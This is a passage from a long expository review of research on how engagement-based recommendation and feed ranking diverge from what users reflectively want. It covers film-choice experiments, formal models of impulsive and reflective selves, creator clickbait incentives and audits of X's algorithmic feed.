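Suppose a platform shows two articles about the same tax change to 1,000 people each. "The tax change nobody is telling you about" gets 100 clicks, and 20 of those readers are glad they opened it. "Couples earning over £60,000 will pay £200 more" gets 40 clicks, and 32 of those readers are glad they did. Ranking by clicks puts the vague headline first, though it satisfies fewer people. The informative headline loses some clicks because couples who earn less can tell from it that the increase doesn't affect them, so they don't need to open the article.

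YouTube's lurid thumbnails are the best-known example of clickbait. Of the reasons clicks diverge from preference, clickbait is probably the easiest to correct, because a platform can see when people open an article and come straight back.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

People can choose what appeals to them now over what they would value later, even when they know exactly what they are choosing. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) tested this with films. It defines a vice as an option with a small reward now and a large drawback later, and a virtue as the opposite. According to an account quoted in The Washington Times (2010), people picked three films from a list of 24, which ranged from *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Mrs. Doubtfire* to *Schindler's List* and *The Piano*. They watched one straight away, another two days later and the last two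 days after that. Most people included *Schindler's List* among their three, but most didn't choose it for the first day.

Read and colleagues compared people who chose all their films at once with people who chose each film when it was time to watch it. Those who chose in advance picked more highbrow films, as predicted. Similarly, people who chose lottery tickets in advance more often picked tickets for a later prize draw over instant-win tickets.

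*four weddings and discount rate* (2009), a blogger's report of a lecture by the economist David Laibson, gives rough figures for a similar experiment. About 60% of participants chose the lowbrow film, *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, when they would watch it that night. When they would watch it a week later, the proportions were roughly reversed. If the blogger's figures are right, the delay changed the choice of at least one person in five.

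Present bias may not be the whole explanation for the three-film result. Read and Loewenstein (1995) had found in *Diversification Bias* that people who choose several things at once for later use pick more variety than people who choose each one just before using it. Someone choosing three films at once might therefore include *Schindler's List* for variety, even if their taste for serious films is the same for next week as for tonight. Read and colleagues expected both present bias and this variety effect, and found both. They ended by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, a question their experiments couldn't answer.

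Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Quickflix, an Australian company, posted DVDs to subscribers from each person's ordered queue of films. Subscribers on the most popular plan could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, and Quickflix sent the next film in the queue whenever they returned one. They therefore chose what to rent in advance but could decide what to watch on the night. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

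The researchers scored 500 films in the Quickflix catalogue using ratings from 145 Americans, who judged how much each film was something they should watch, for its long-term benefits, and how much it was something they wanted to watch, for its short-term benefits. Each film's score was its "should" rating minus its "want" rating. A statistical model based on genre, age and similar features extended the scores to all 17,258 films. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, scored highest, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, scored lowest.

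Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. They kept a film one standard deviation higher on the scale 2% longer, or about six hours on an average holding time of 12 days. They would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they returned the later one first 13.3% of the time if the earlier one had the higher should score, and 11.3% if it had the lower. Milkman and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because some customers had already watched the earlier film before the later one arrived.

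Scoring films mostly by genre probably blurs the effect too. A commenter on *More on Netflix* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, described how he and his wife rented one vice and one virtue at a time, always watched the vice first, and often never watched the virtue. *Before Sunrise* was once their vice, because they had already seen it and it was the easy choice.

A customer might also have a sensible reason to hold on to a documentary, such as saving it for the rare evening when she is in the mood. Milkman and colleagues argue that a sensible habit shouldn't fade with practice, but the effect was more than a third smaller for customers whose number of rentals was one standard deviation above average. This is suggestive, although practice might also teach people to predict their moods and order a documentary at the right time. When 121 people who had rented DVDs were asked why they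 had ever returned such a pair out of order, 64.5% said the want film was more appealing at the time, while 31.4% said they had been saving the should film for the right mood.

The two bodies of evidence agree on the direction of the effect but differ greatly on its size. Choosing on a feed is more like choosing what to watch tonight than what to watch next week, because almost everything a user does there takes effect at once. A feed without a save button records no choices for later. At Quickflix, the effect faded as customers gained experience, which gives some support to the view that experienced users can look after themselves. But Quickflix customers had unwatched discs at home to remind them of what they had meant to watch, and people scrolling through a feed have no such reminder.

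### Choices made in a hurry

People who choose quickly may also rely on things they would ignore if they took their time. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this for racial and gender bias in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They assigned the strangers names that signal race and gender at random, so the names had no connection with the quality of the films. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, were warned this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

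Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Among those in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points, and they chose films recommended by outsiders about 18% of the time. When Agan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 753 white men, the difference was slightly larger without the rush (0.8 points) than with it (0.5 points), and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

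The researchers then trained a ranking model on each set of choices. In the first experiment, the model trained on hurried choices put own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the model trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, although the choices had shown no clear bias. A model that predicts clicks from a few features doesn't capture what was peculiar to each choice, so a small but consistent bias makes up a larger share of what it does capture. Sorting recommendations by predicted clicks then turns slight differences in the predictions into differences of several places. This explains how a ranking can magnify a bias, but the second experiment is weak evidence because the hurried men showed no more bias than the others.

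Agan (2025) registered a plan for a larger follow-up experiment under the same title. It will make two comparisons of about 1,600 white men each, one of them with a one-minute limit, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. Agan estimates that the smallest difference between conditions the follow-up could reliably detect is 2.1 points. The first experiment found a difference of 1.7 points, so the follow-up could miss an effect of that size and leave the matter unsettled.

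Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook as it was before 2023. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated the posts from people that appeared in the first 60 items of their feeds, on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to". Among posts that users wanted equally, those from people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places. The researchers found no detectable difference in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. Surveys showed that people think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

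That contrast fits the theory, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in many other ways. They also asked users how familiar the suggested friends were rather than whether they wanted to see them. A comparison within the feed is more direct. Among 104 American users, posts from their own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Users might have hidden a preference for their own race, but none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race.

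Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives another reason why ranking systems might favour quick behaviour. She argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model trained for accuracy would then learn most about the least considered behaviour. This is still a hypothesis, but a platform could test it by comparing how well its models predict quick and slow reactions.

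Agan and colleagues think platforms could use the difference between fast and slow actions to correct for the gap between engagement and preference. For example, people might often pause over a certain kind of post but rarely share it after reading it through. A model could learn which kinds of post show this pattern, and the platform could adjust their scores. This method doesn't require survey answers about the posts themselves, but it assumes that the slower action is closer to what people want.

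### Engagement that expresses dislike

Some engagement expresses dislike, as Dan's eleven replies about the referee did. An audit of X, described below, measured how users felt about the posts they replied to. Lerman expects systems that optimise engagement to amplify whatever provokes anger, fear and envy, because these emotions reliably produce a response.

Engagement driven by dislike is a more serious problem for a ranking system than engagement driven by haste. A hurried click usually overstates how much someone wanted a post, but angry replies can reverse the signal, giving the highest scores to the posts a user likes least. However, a user may still be glad to have seen an unpleasant post, as with Chandra's famine report.

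### What a minute of watch time measures

Watch time avoids the problem with headlines, because a viewer who feels cheated can leave. But it depends heavily on the video's length. A viewer who gives up halfway through a 20-minute lecture adds ten minutes of watch time, but she adds only two by finishing a two-minute video that shows her how to mend a tap. Percentage watched ranks the tap video higher, at 100% against 50%, though it gives short videos an advantage regardless of content.

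People's later judgements seem to depend much less on length. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. Participants rated their feelings during each clip and gave an overall rating afterwards, and the length of the clips had little effect on the overall ratings. If the same is true of feeds, a system that maximises watch time is maximising something that barely affects how people remember the experience. Their memories aren't necessarily the right standard, though, because someone who forgets how long she spent watching videos may also forget what she gave up to watch them. Survey ratings collected the next day could therefore be too high for long videos.

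Autoplay inflates watch time further. If a viewer falls asleep during one episode and two more play, the platform records three episodes watched. Less extreme cases are harder to classify, because a person who lets the next video run may be enjoying it or may just not have turned it off. Agan and colleagues cite a 2021 *New York Times* report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and playing time. Commenting takes a decision that letting a video play does not, and a simple weighted average doesn't correct for this difference.

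### What happens when a system optimises the measure

These causes make engagement an imperfect measure of preference, and ranking by engagement adds a separate problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Selecting the items with the highest engagement can produce part of this effect even if nobody changes their behaviour.

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates for a real feed. Each item has a reflective value *V*, which is how much the user would endorse having seen it, and an appetite *A*, which is how strongly it attracts her in the moment. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so the average item scores 0 and most items lie between −2 and 2. Engagement combines them:

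engagement = *V* + *kA*

The number *k* is the weight of appetite relative to value. The system looks at 1,000 items and shows the one with the highest engagement. If it could choose by *V* instead, the chosen item would have an expected *V* of about 3.24, which is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. When it chooses by engagement, the expected value is 3.24 multiplied by the correlation between *V* and engagement. If *r* is the correlation between *V* and *A*, this gives:

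expected *V* = 3.24 × (1 + *kr*) / √(1 + *k*² + 2*kr*)

| Correlation between value and appetite | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| *r* = −0.25 | 1.98 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
| *r* = −0.6 | 1.45 | −0.40 | −1.45 |

When value and appetite are independent and *k* is 2, the chosen item's expected scores are 1.45 for value and 2.90 for appetite. The average item has no such imbalance, but the chosen item does because the easiest way to reach the top of the list is to have an unusually high appetite score. Unlike the effect of accidental taps, the imbalance doesn't average out as more people see the item.

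In this model, selecting items by a poor measure can still leave the user better off. A random item has an expected value of 0, so 1.45 is a clear improvement, though well short of 3.24. Selection harms the user when 1 + *kr* is negative, makes no difference when it is zero, and helps her when it is positive, though less than it could.

Searching through more items amplifies the measure's effect on the value of the chosen item, whether that effect is good or bad. With a million candidates, the expected maximum rises from 3.24 to about 4.86. If *k* is 2 and value and appetite are independent, the chosen item's expected value rises from 1.45 to 2.17, though it falls further behind the best available item. If *k* is still 2 but *r* is −0.6, the expected value falls from −0.40 to −0.60.

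This result is fairly mild because it assumes a normal distribution. If a few items scored far higher on appetite than a normal distribution would produce, and value had no such extremes, a large enough search would choose almost entirely by appetite. If value and appetite were also independent, the expected value of the chosen item would then fall back towards 0, so a bigger search would lose most of the benefit.

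The illustration also leaves out creators, who respond to what the ranking rewards. When *k* is 2, an hour spent making a video more tempting produces twice as much engagement as an hour spent adding the same amount of value. A creator with limited time will therefore tend to spend less of it on accuracy or editing. This lowers the value of the available videos and may push *r* below zero, so a measure that worked tolerably well on old videos could do harm once people start making videos to score well on it.

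### How strong the argument can be

In its strongest form, the case against engagement is that optimising for it gives people worse feeds than random selection would. In the illustration, this happens only if appetite counts for more than value and the two are opposed strongly enough. If appetite counts twice as much as value (*k* = 2), the correlation between them, *r*, must be below −0.5. If it counts five times as much (*k* = 5), *r* need only be below −0.2. If they count equally, selecting by engagement never does worse than chance, however strongly they conflict, short of being exact opposites.

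Nobody has measured *k* and *r* for a real feed, but film ratings offer a rough comparison. Across the 500 films that Milkman and colleagues scored, the correlation between should and want ratings was −0.22. If value and appetite were related in the same way, *k* would have to exceed about 4.5 before engagement did worse than chance. The true correlation could be more negative, since each film had fewer than nine raters on average and noisy ratings pull a correlation towards zero. People also wouldn't always endorse watching a film they think they should watch. Value and appetite may be far more opposed among political posts than among films, since few films are made to insult people. Ranking by engagement could therefore improve someone's film suggestions and make their political feed worse.

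Doing better than chance is also a low standard. An expected value above 0 means that the chosen item is better, on average, than a random candidate from the same pool, but the user might still wish she had put the phone down. The illustration can't show whether people spend more time on feeds than they would choose to.

The weaker claim, that choosing by engagement loses a lot of value, requires only that appetite has some weight and isn't a perfect guide to value. No platform can observe reflective preferences, so the 3.24 is unattainable, and it is fairer to compare engagement with another flawed measure. Suppose a platform could ask about every item and get answers equal to *V* plus a random error that varies as much as *V*. Choosing by those answers would give an expected value of 2.29, compared with 1.45 for engagement when *k* is 2 and appetite is unrelated to value. Even a quite inaccurate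 survey could therefore be a better target than engagement, as long as its errors were unrelated to appetite.

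## A formal model of a user with two sets of preferences

The illustration with *k* and *r* assumed that appetite raises engagement without showing how. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, derive engagement from one repeated decision, whether to look at one more item or leave. They assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, like the host who kept refilling the chips. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, since few guests regret eating too much salad. But the host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guests will regret what they ate. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a user's feed by her past activity would have the same problem, even though it would earn nothing from her clicks.

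### The impulsive self and the reflective self

The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item tempts it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides only when the impulsive self isn't tempted. Kleinberg and colleagues call the two selves system 1 and system 2, but they don't rely on the psychological theory behind those names. Four numbers describe the feed and the user's alternatives:

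- *v*, the value: the average benefit an item gives the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W*, the outside option: what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self would still gain from the next.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to take one more.

A session has a part that the reflective self wants, which may be followed by an overrun. The wanted part includes the first item, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is:

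1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

Each one has value *v* and takes time worth *W*, so the wanted part is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) on average. The impulsive self does no harm during this part, because it can only make the user stay when the reflective self already wants to.

Once the reflective self has had enough, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. If the last wanted item doesn't tempt it, she leaves at once. The expected length of the overrun is therefore:

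*p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

These items bring the reflective self nothing and cost *W* each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the likely overrun into account. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

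### Sessions that lengthen for opposite reasons

Suppose an hour spent on items elsewhere is worth as much to the user as an hour of anything else she might do, so *W* can be set at 1 per item. Let *v* be 1.5 and *q* be 0.9, so she wants ten items on average. The platform then tests feeds that differ only in moreishness.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
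| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow by half as the user's benefit falls to zero, and if the feed becomes any more moreish, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who go "cold turkey", who are often among a platform's heaviest users just before they delete their accounts. They prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, making sessions as long as possible leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, whatever the particular numbers. As long as she gains anything from visiting, the platform can make the feed slightly more moreish and keep her for longer without driving her away.

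Real users have different outside options, so they would quit at different points. A platform that tracked only the session lengths of remaining users might not notice the others leaving, although it could see signs of this in the number of users who return.

Suppose the platform leaves moreishness at zero and finds content that interests the reflective self for longer, raising *q* from 0.9 to 14/15. The expected session again grows from 10 items to 15, but utility rises from 5 to 7.5. An engineer who sees only the longer sessions can't tell whether utility has risen to 7.5 or fallen to 0. More data on session length wouldn't help, because the average is 15 in both cases.

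### When temptation and value rise together

Content that tempts people is often more enjoyable on reflection. To represent this, let *v* be 1.5 + 0.4*p*, so that value rises with moreishness, and keep *q* at 0.9.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 5 |
| About 0.90 | About 18.6 | 0 |

Making the feed more moreish helps the user at first, because the extra value applies to all ten items she wants and the overrun is still short. But the overrun grows ever faster as *p* approaches 1, and beyond *p* = 0.5 each further increase lowers her utility. Her utility is highest when sessions last 11 items, whereas engagement is highest at about 18.6, where she is again on the point of quitting.

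Checking its metric early could mislead a platform here. If it surveyed users while increasing *p* from 0 to 0.5, it would find that longer sessions went with greater satisfaction and might reasonably adopt session length as its target. Maximising session length would then take it past the best feed. So evidence that engagement tracks what people want on today's feed doesn't show that it will still do so after the platform has optimised for engagement.

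### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues use "content manifold" for the combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* that a platform can reach with its content. They compare the feed with the longest sessions to the feed that is best for the user. If the first is strictly worse for the user and the second has strictly shorter sessions, they prove that the first must be more moreish than the second, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both.

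A longer span with a lower value is harmful even if nothing tempts the impulsive self. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary also titled *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video might solve her problem, while a series of confusing ones would keep her watching for much longer. With invented numbers, suppose clear tutorials have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5. She watches two on average and gains (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. If confusing tutorials have a value of 1.2 and a span of 0.9, she watches ten on average and gains (1.2 − 1)/0.1 = 2. The confusing tutorials make her sessions five times as long and halve her benefit, even though she never watches anything against her better judgement.

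The model also has cases where engagement works well. If there is no moreishness and the platform can only change its content in ways that raise value and span together, the feed with the longest sessions is also the best one for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest on their conference poster that the calculus tutorial with the most views may be the best one.

They also prove a limit on how much engagement can cost when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose *p* never exceeds *a*, and every *v* lies within *b* of some central value *v*₀. Maximising engagement then loses at most:

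2*b* × (session length on the best feed) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.02, *v*₀ is 1.5 and sessions on the best feed last 10 items, the loss is at most 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48, out of a utility of about 5. A platform in this position could safely keep using session length. If moreishness could reach 0.5, the bound on the loss would rise to 1.92. But no platform observes *p* or *v*, so it can't check directly whether it meets the conditions.

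### Surveys, breaks and thumbnails

A platform could ask people how they felt about each session, but the answers are easy to misread. On the earlier feed, with *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the formula that Kleinberg and colleagues derive for sessions of a given length gives an average utility of about 3.2 for sessions of 10 items and about 8.1 for sessions of 20. Most long sessions on this feed are long because the reflective self stayed interested. A platform that saw these figures might decide that long sessions are good for people and raise moreishness to 0.8, which would cut average utility from 4 to 1. Comparing versions of the feed avoids this mistake, because it shows whether the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction.

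Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low value and low moreishness. Suppose one item in twenty is a reminder that takes as long as any other item, has no value or moreishness, and leaves the span unchanged. On the feed with *p* = 5/6, reminders reduce average moreishness to 0.79 and average value to 1.425. The user's utility rises from 0 to 0.45, and her sessions shorten from 15 items to 13.8. On the feed with *p* = 0, sessions stay at 10 items, but her utility drops from 5 to 4.25 because the reminders take up time she was spending well. A platform can therefore learn something about its content from how people respond to reminders. If many people leave straight after seeing one, the feed was probably keeping them past the point where they wanted to stop.

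A similar question is how many thumbnails to show on sites where the user chooses what to watch next. Showing more gives the reflective self better options, but also makes it more likely that one will tempt the impulsive self before the reflective self has chosen. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. In the paper's numerical examples, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that maximised utility. Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case where the engagement-maximising number was lower, because a user with many options may become choosier and leave sooner for fear of getting drawn in.

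### What the model takes for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which assumes that this self deserves that authority. Their utility formula leaves out the impulsive self's enjoyment. If the pleasure of each item in the overrun were worth 0.5 and counted, the five extra items at *p* = 5/6 would lower the user's utility by 2.5 instead of 5, leaving a total of 2.5 instead of 0. If the pleasure were worth 1, the overrun would cause no loss and moreishness would be harmless. Someone who thinks Ana's goat videos are worth watching just because they make her laugh will want to count some of this pleasure.

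The model also treats items as independent draws from a fixed pool. A real feed adjusts while the user scrolls, so moreishness could increase during a session as the system learns what keeps her scrolling. The user in the model stays the same from week to week, so moreishness differs from addiction, where past consumption changes what a person gets from the next dose. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits to later work. They did try a version in which the reflective self's interest declines steadily instead of stopping at a random moment, and the user behaved in much the same way.

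Foresight matters more, because it is the user's only protection. In the model, her utility can't fall below zero because she anticipates the overrun and stays away. If she instead always expected to leave as soon as she had had enough, she would open the app whenever *v* exceeded *W*, however moreish it was. At *p* = 0.9 she would stay for 19 items and end up with a utility of 5 − 9 = −4. The platform would record its longest sessions yet, and she would not suddenly leave, so it would miss that warning. She can avoid this without knowing *p* if she has a rough sense of how visits usually turn out, which she may get from experience. But foresight doesn't help when a friend sends her a video and she opens the app without having decided to visit.

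A user with foresight might train the algorithm as well as stay away from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such a user. Her reflective self decides whether to start on a recommendation, her impulsive self decides how long she stays, and the algorithm learns from what she accepts. In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. If a session with the singer lasts 40 minutes and a calm one lasts 16, the algorithm gets more listening time from the singer as long as the listener accepts those songs more than 40% of the time. To get better recommendations later, she would have to turn the singer down more than 60% of the time, even though she enjoys the songs.

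Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she plans. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon and must plan beyond it to steer the algorithm. Otherwise, they end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, and other people's tastes make it harder for her to stand out. A button that does nothing except take an extra click reduces the burden considerably, since she can signal that she isn't interested without giving up the item. The theorems assume the algorithm already has an accurate model of its users' strategies, and they don't establish how many real people plan far enough ahead.

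### Worthy recommendations that nobody watches

Session length doesn't show which items people choose. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item an enrichment score for its lasting value and a temptation score for its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest weighted average of the two, and one option is to do something off the platform. As an example, one of the three researchers describes ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returning it unwatched four months later, and finally seeing it on a 15-hour flight.

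An example with invented scores shows why the flight made a difference. The user weights enrichment and temptation equally.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Staring at the seat in front | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At home, if the platform recommends only the documentary, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, she watches it and gets 5. On the flight, she would watch the documentary if it were the only recommendation, but if the platform added the comedy, she would choose that instead and her enrichment would be 3 lower. The best recommendation depends on what she would otherwise do. For a student who should be revising, Anwar and colleagues conclude that the platform should recommend something dull or nothing at all, which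 few companies would want to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to build the recommendations one item at a time, always adding the item that most increases the enrichment the user can be expected to consume. The proof assumes that the platform knows every user's scores. In practice, it would have to estimate them by comparing users' choices with their ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations and tests on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the method did better than systems that ignored temptation. The researchers think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a recommended post is nearly the same as consuming it.

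### Losses without inner conflict

People who doubt that users have a separate set of reflective preferences can still have reason to worry about engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who pick the best option available, whether or not it was recommended. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which kind each user prefers, but it can learn from their choices.

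A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the loss arises. One user in ten loves railway films. A railway film is worth 4 to her, a popular comedy 1.2, and her outside option 1. If the platform offers two comedies, she watches one every time, so the loss doesn't appear in the record of her choices. If the platform replaces one comedy with a railway film, she watches that instead, and her gain over the outside option rises from 0.2 to 3, while everyone else can still watch the remaining comedy. Engagement stays the same because she was already watching something.

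Besbes and colleagues recommend showing new users a mixture of popular and niche items for this reason. They show that the more a platform cares about the future, the closer it can come to maximizing both utility and engagement. The result depends on the model's assumptions about tastes, so it isn't a forecast for any real service, but it suggests that a patient company may lose very little engagement by optimizing for utility instead.

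### Creators who supply quality or clickbait

All these models take the available content as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators decide what to make. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, which users like, and an amount of gaming tricks such as sensational headlines, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, and the platform shows the most engaging item that the user would still accept. In the simplest version:

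engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/*t* + baseline

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and the baseline is an item's value when its creator makes no effort. The Kleinberg model fits this form if quality stands for *q*/(1 − *q*) and tricks for *p*/(1 − *p*), apart from constants that don't affect the ranking.

Suppose tolerance and the baseline are both 1 and adding tricks takes no effort. A creator with a quality of 0.5 can add tricks up to a level of 1.5, where the user's utility is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0 and any more would make her refuse the item. A creator who stops earlier loses the recommendation to one who doesn't. If the platform picked items at random, creators would add neither quality nor tricks, and the user's utility would be the baseline of 1. Engagement-based ranking therefore gives her lower utility than random selection would, as in the strongest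 version of the case against engagement.

The result holds only if users get some value from content made without effort. If they get none, their welfare is zero whether the platform selects content by engagement or at random. Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for users who all have the same tolerance, but with two kinds of user they found examples in which selecting by engagement is better for users than selecting at random. Random selection is also an unappealing alternative, since it gives creators no reason to make good content.

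In this model, tricks and quality rise together, because a creator who adds tricks needs more quality to keep the user from refusing. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2023 dataset in which 1,730 Twitter users had rated posts from their feeds. They used the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the theory, because likes are a form of engagement, and angry posts may get more of them from people who share the anger, whatever the quality of the posts.

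Surprisingly, making tricks more expensive in this model can lower the quality people consume. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so she won't spend more than that. If tricks are free, she can spend it all on quality, reaching a quality of 1, and still add the tricks she needs to compete. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, the same budget buys a quality of only 1/3, because the rest goes on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms should publish their ranking metrics, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But when tricks are free, creators add enough of them to cancel the extra quality, and the user's utility is still zero. The model also assumes that tricks are always a cheaper way to gain engagement than quality, so it doesn't cover a platform that penalises clickbait heavily enough to reverse that.

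Immorlica and colleagues also prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, provided users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks. Creators who try to satisfy one kind of user give up on the others, so under engagement-based ranking they compete for small audiences and invest little in quality. To rank by quality, a platform would need some way to observe it, perhaps from occasional feedback. The platform would also be unlikely to discover the benefit in an ordinary A/B test. When both groups in the test see rankings of the same pool of content, ranking by engagement always produces more engagement, and creators have little reason to change what they make for a test that reaches only a few of their viewers.

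## What audits of social media feeds found

The models in the previous section show how engagement-based ranking could give people feeds they wouldn't choose on reflection. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers have copied posts from people's own accounts and compared what the algorithm selected with what those people said they valued or wanted to see. The main audits concern X, where users can switch between an algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological feed, "Following".

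### The values that the For You feed promotes

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values and installed a browser extension that copied posts from both feeds. The researchers compared participants' values with those in the posts using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which fall into four clusters. Self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature; conservation, tradition, security and obeying rules; openness to change, independence and stimulation; and self-enhancement, achievement and power.

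The researchers examined which posts from accounts a user already followed were more likely to be promoted by the For You feed. This separates the algorithm's choices from the user's choice of whom to follow, but it leaves out posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Posts expressing conservation values got the largest boost (a regression coefficient of 0.133), and those expressing openness to change got a smaller one (0.034). The algorithm demoted posts expressing self-transcendence (−0.054) and self-enhancement (−0.036). Among individual values, it promoted posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and demoted those expressing caring and dependability.

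Epstein and colleagues compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which For You promoted them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302. The algorithm's promotion of some of those posts over others ran slightly against users' values, with a correlation of −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

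| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What For You promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought For You promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

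A correlation of −0.150 is weak. Two random orderings of 19 values typically have a correlation about 0.24 away from zero, so −0.150 is little evidence about any one person's feed, but across hundreds of people it is evidence of a general tendency. The preregistered second study again found a large difference between the parties, but the result for Republicans changed sign. The evidence that X promotes posts at odds with users' values is therefore fairly good for Democrats and poor for Republicans.

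The promotion coefficients appear to come from all users' posts pooled together. If so, the study compares each person's values with what the feed promotes in general, rather than with what it shows that person. The gap between the parties would then show only that Democrats and Republicans hold different values, not that the algorithm had learned to treat them differently. The political direction does fit a separate experiment with nearly 5,000 users, in which switching on For You moved opinions towards conservative views (Nature Asia, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes*, 2026).

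### How the researchers checked the labels

A language model decided which values each post expressed. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), much the same team tested this method on 5,211 posts from X users' feeds. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate 30 posts each on a 0-to-6 scale for how strongly a post expressed a value. Even trained raters often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for equality and had nothing to do with tradition, but they differed widely on whether it expressed humility.

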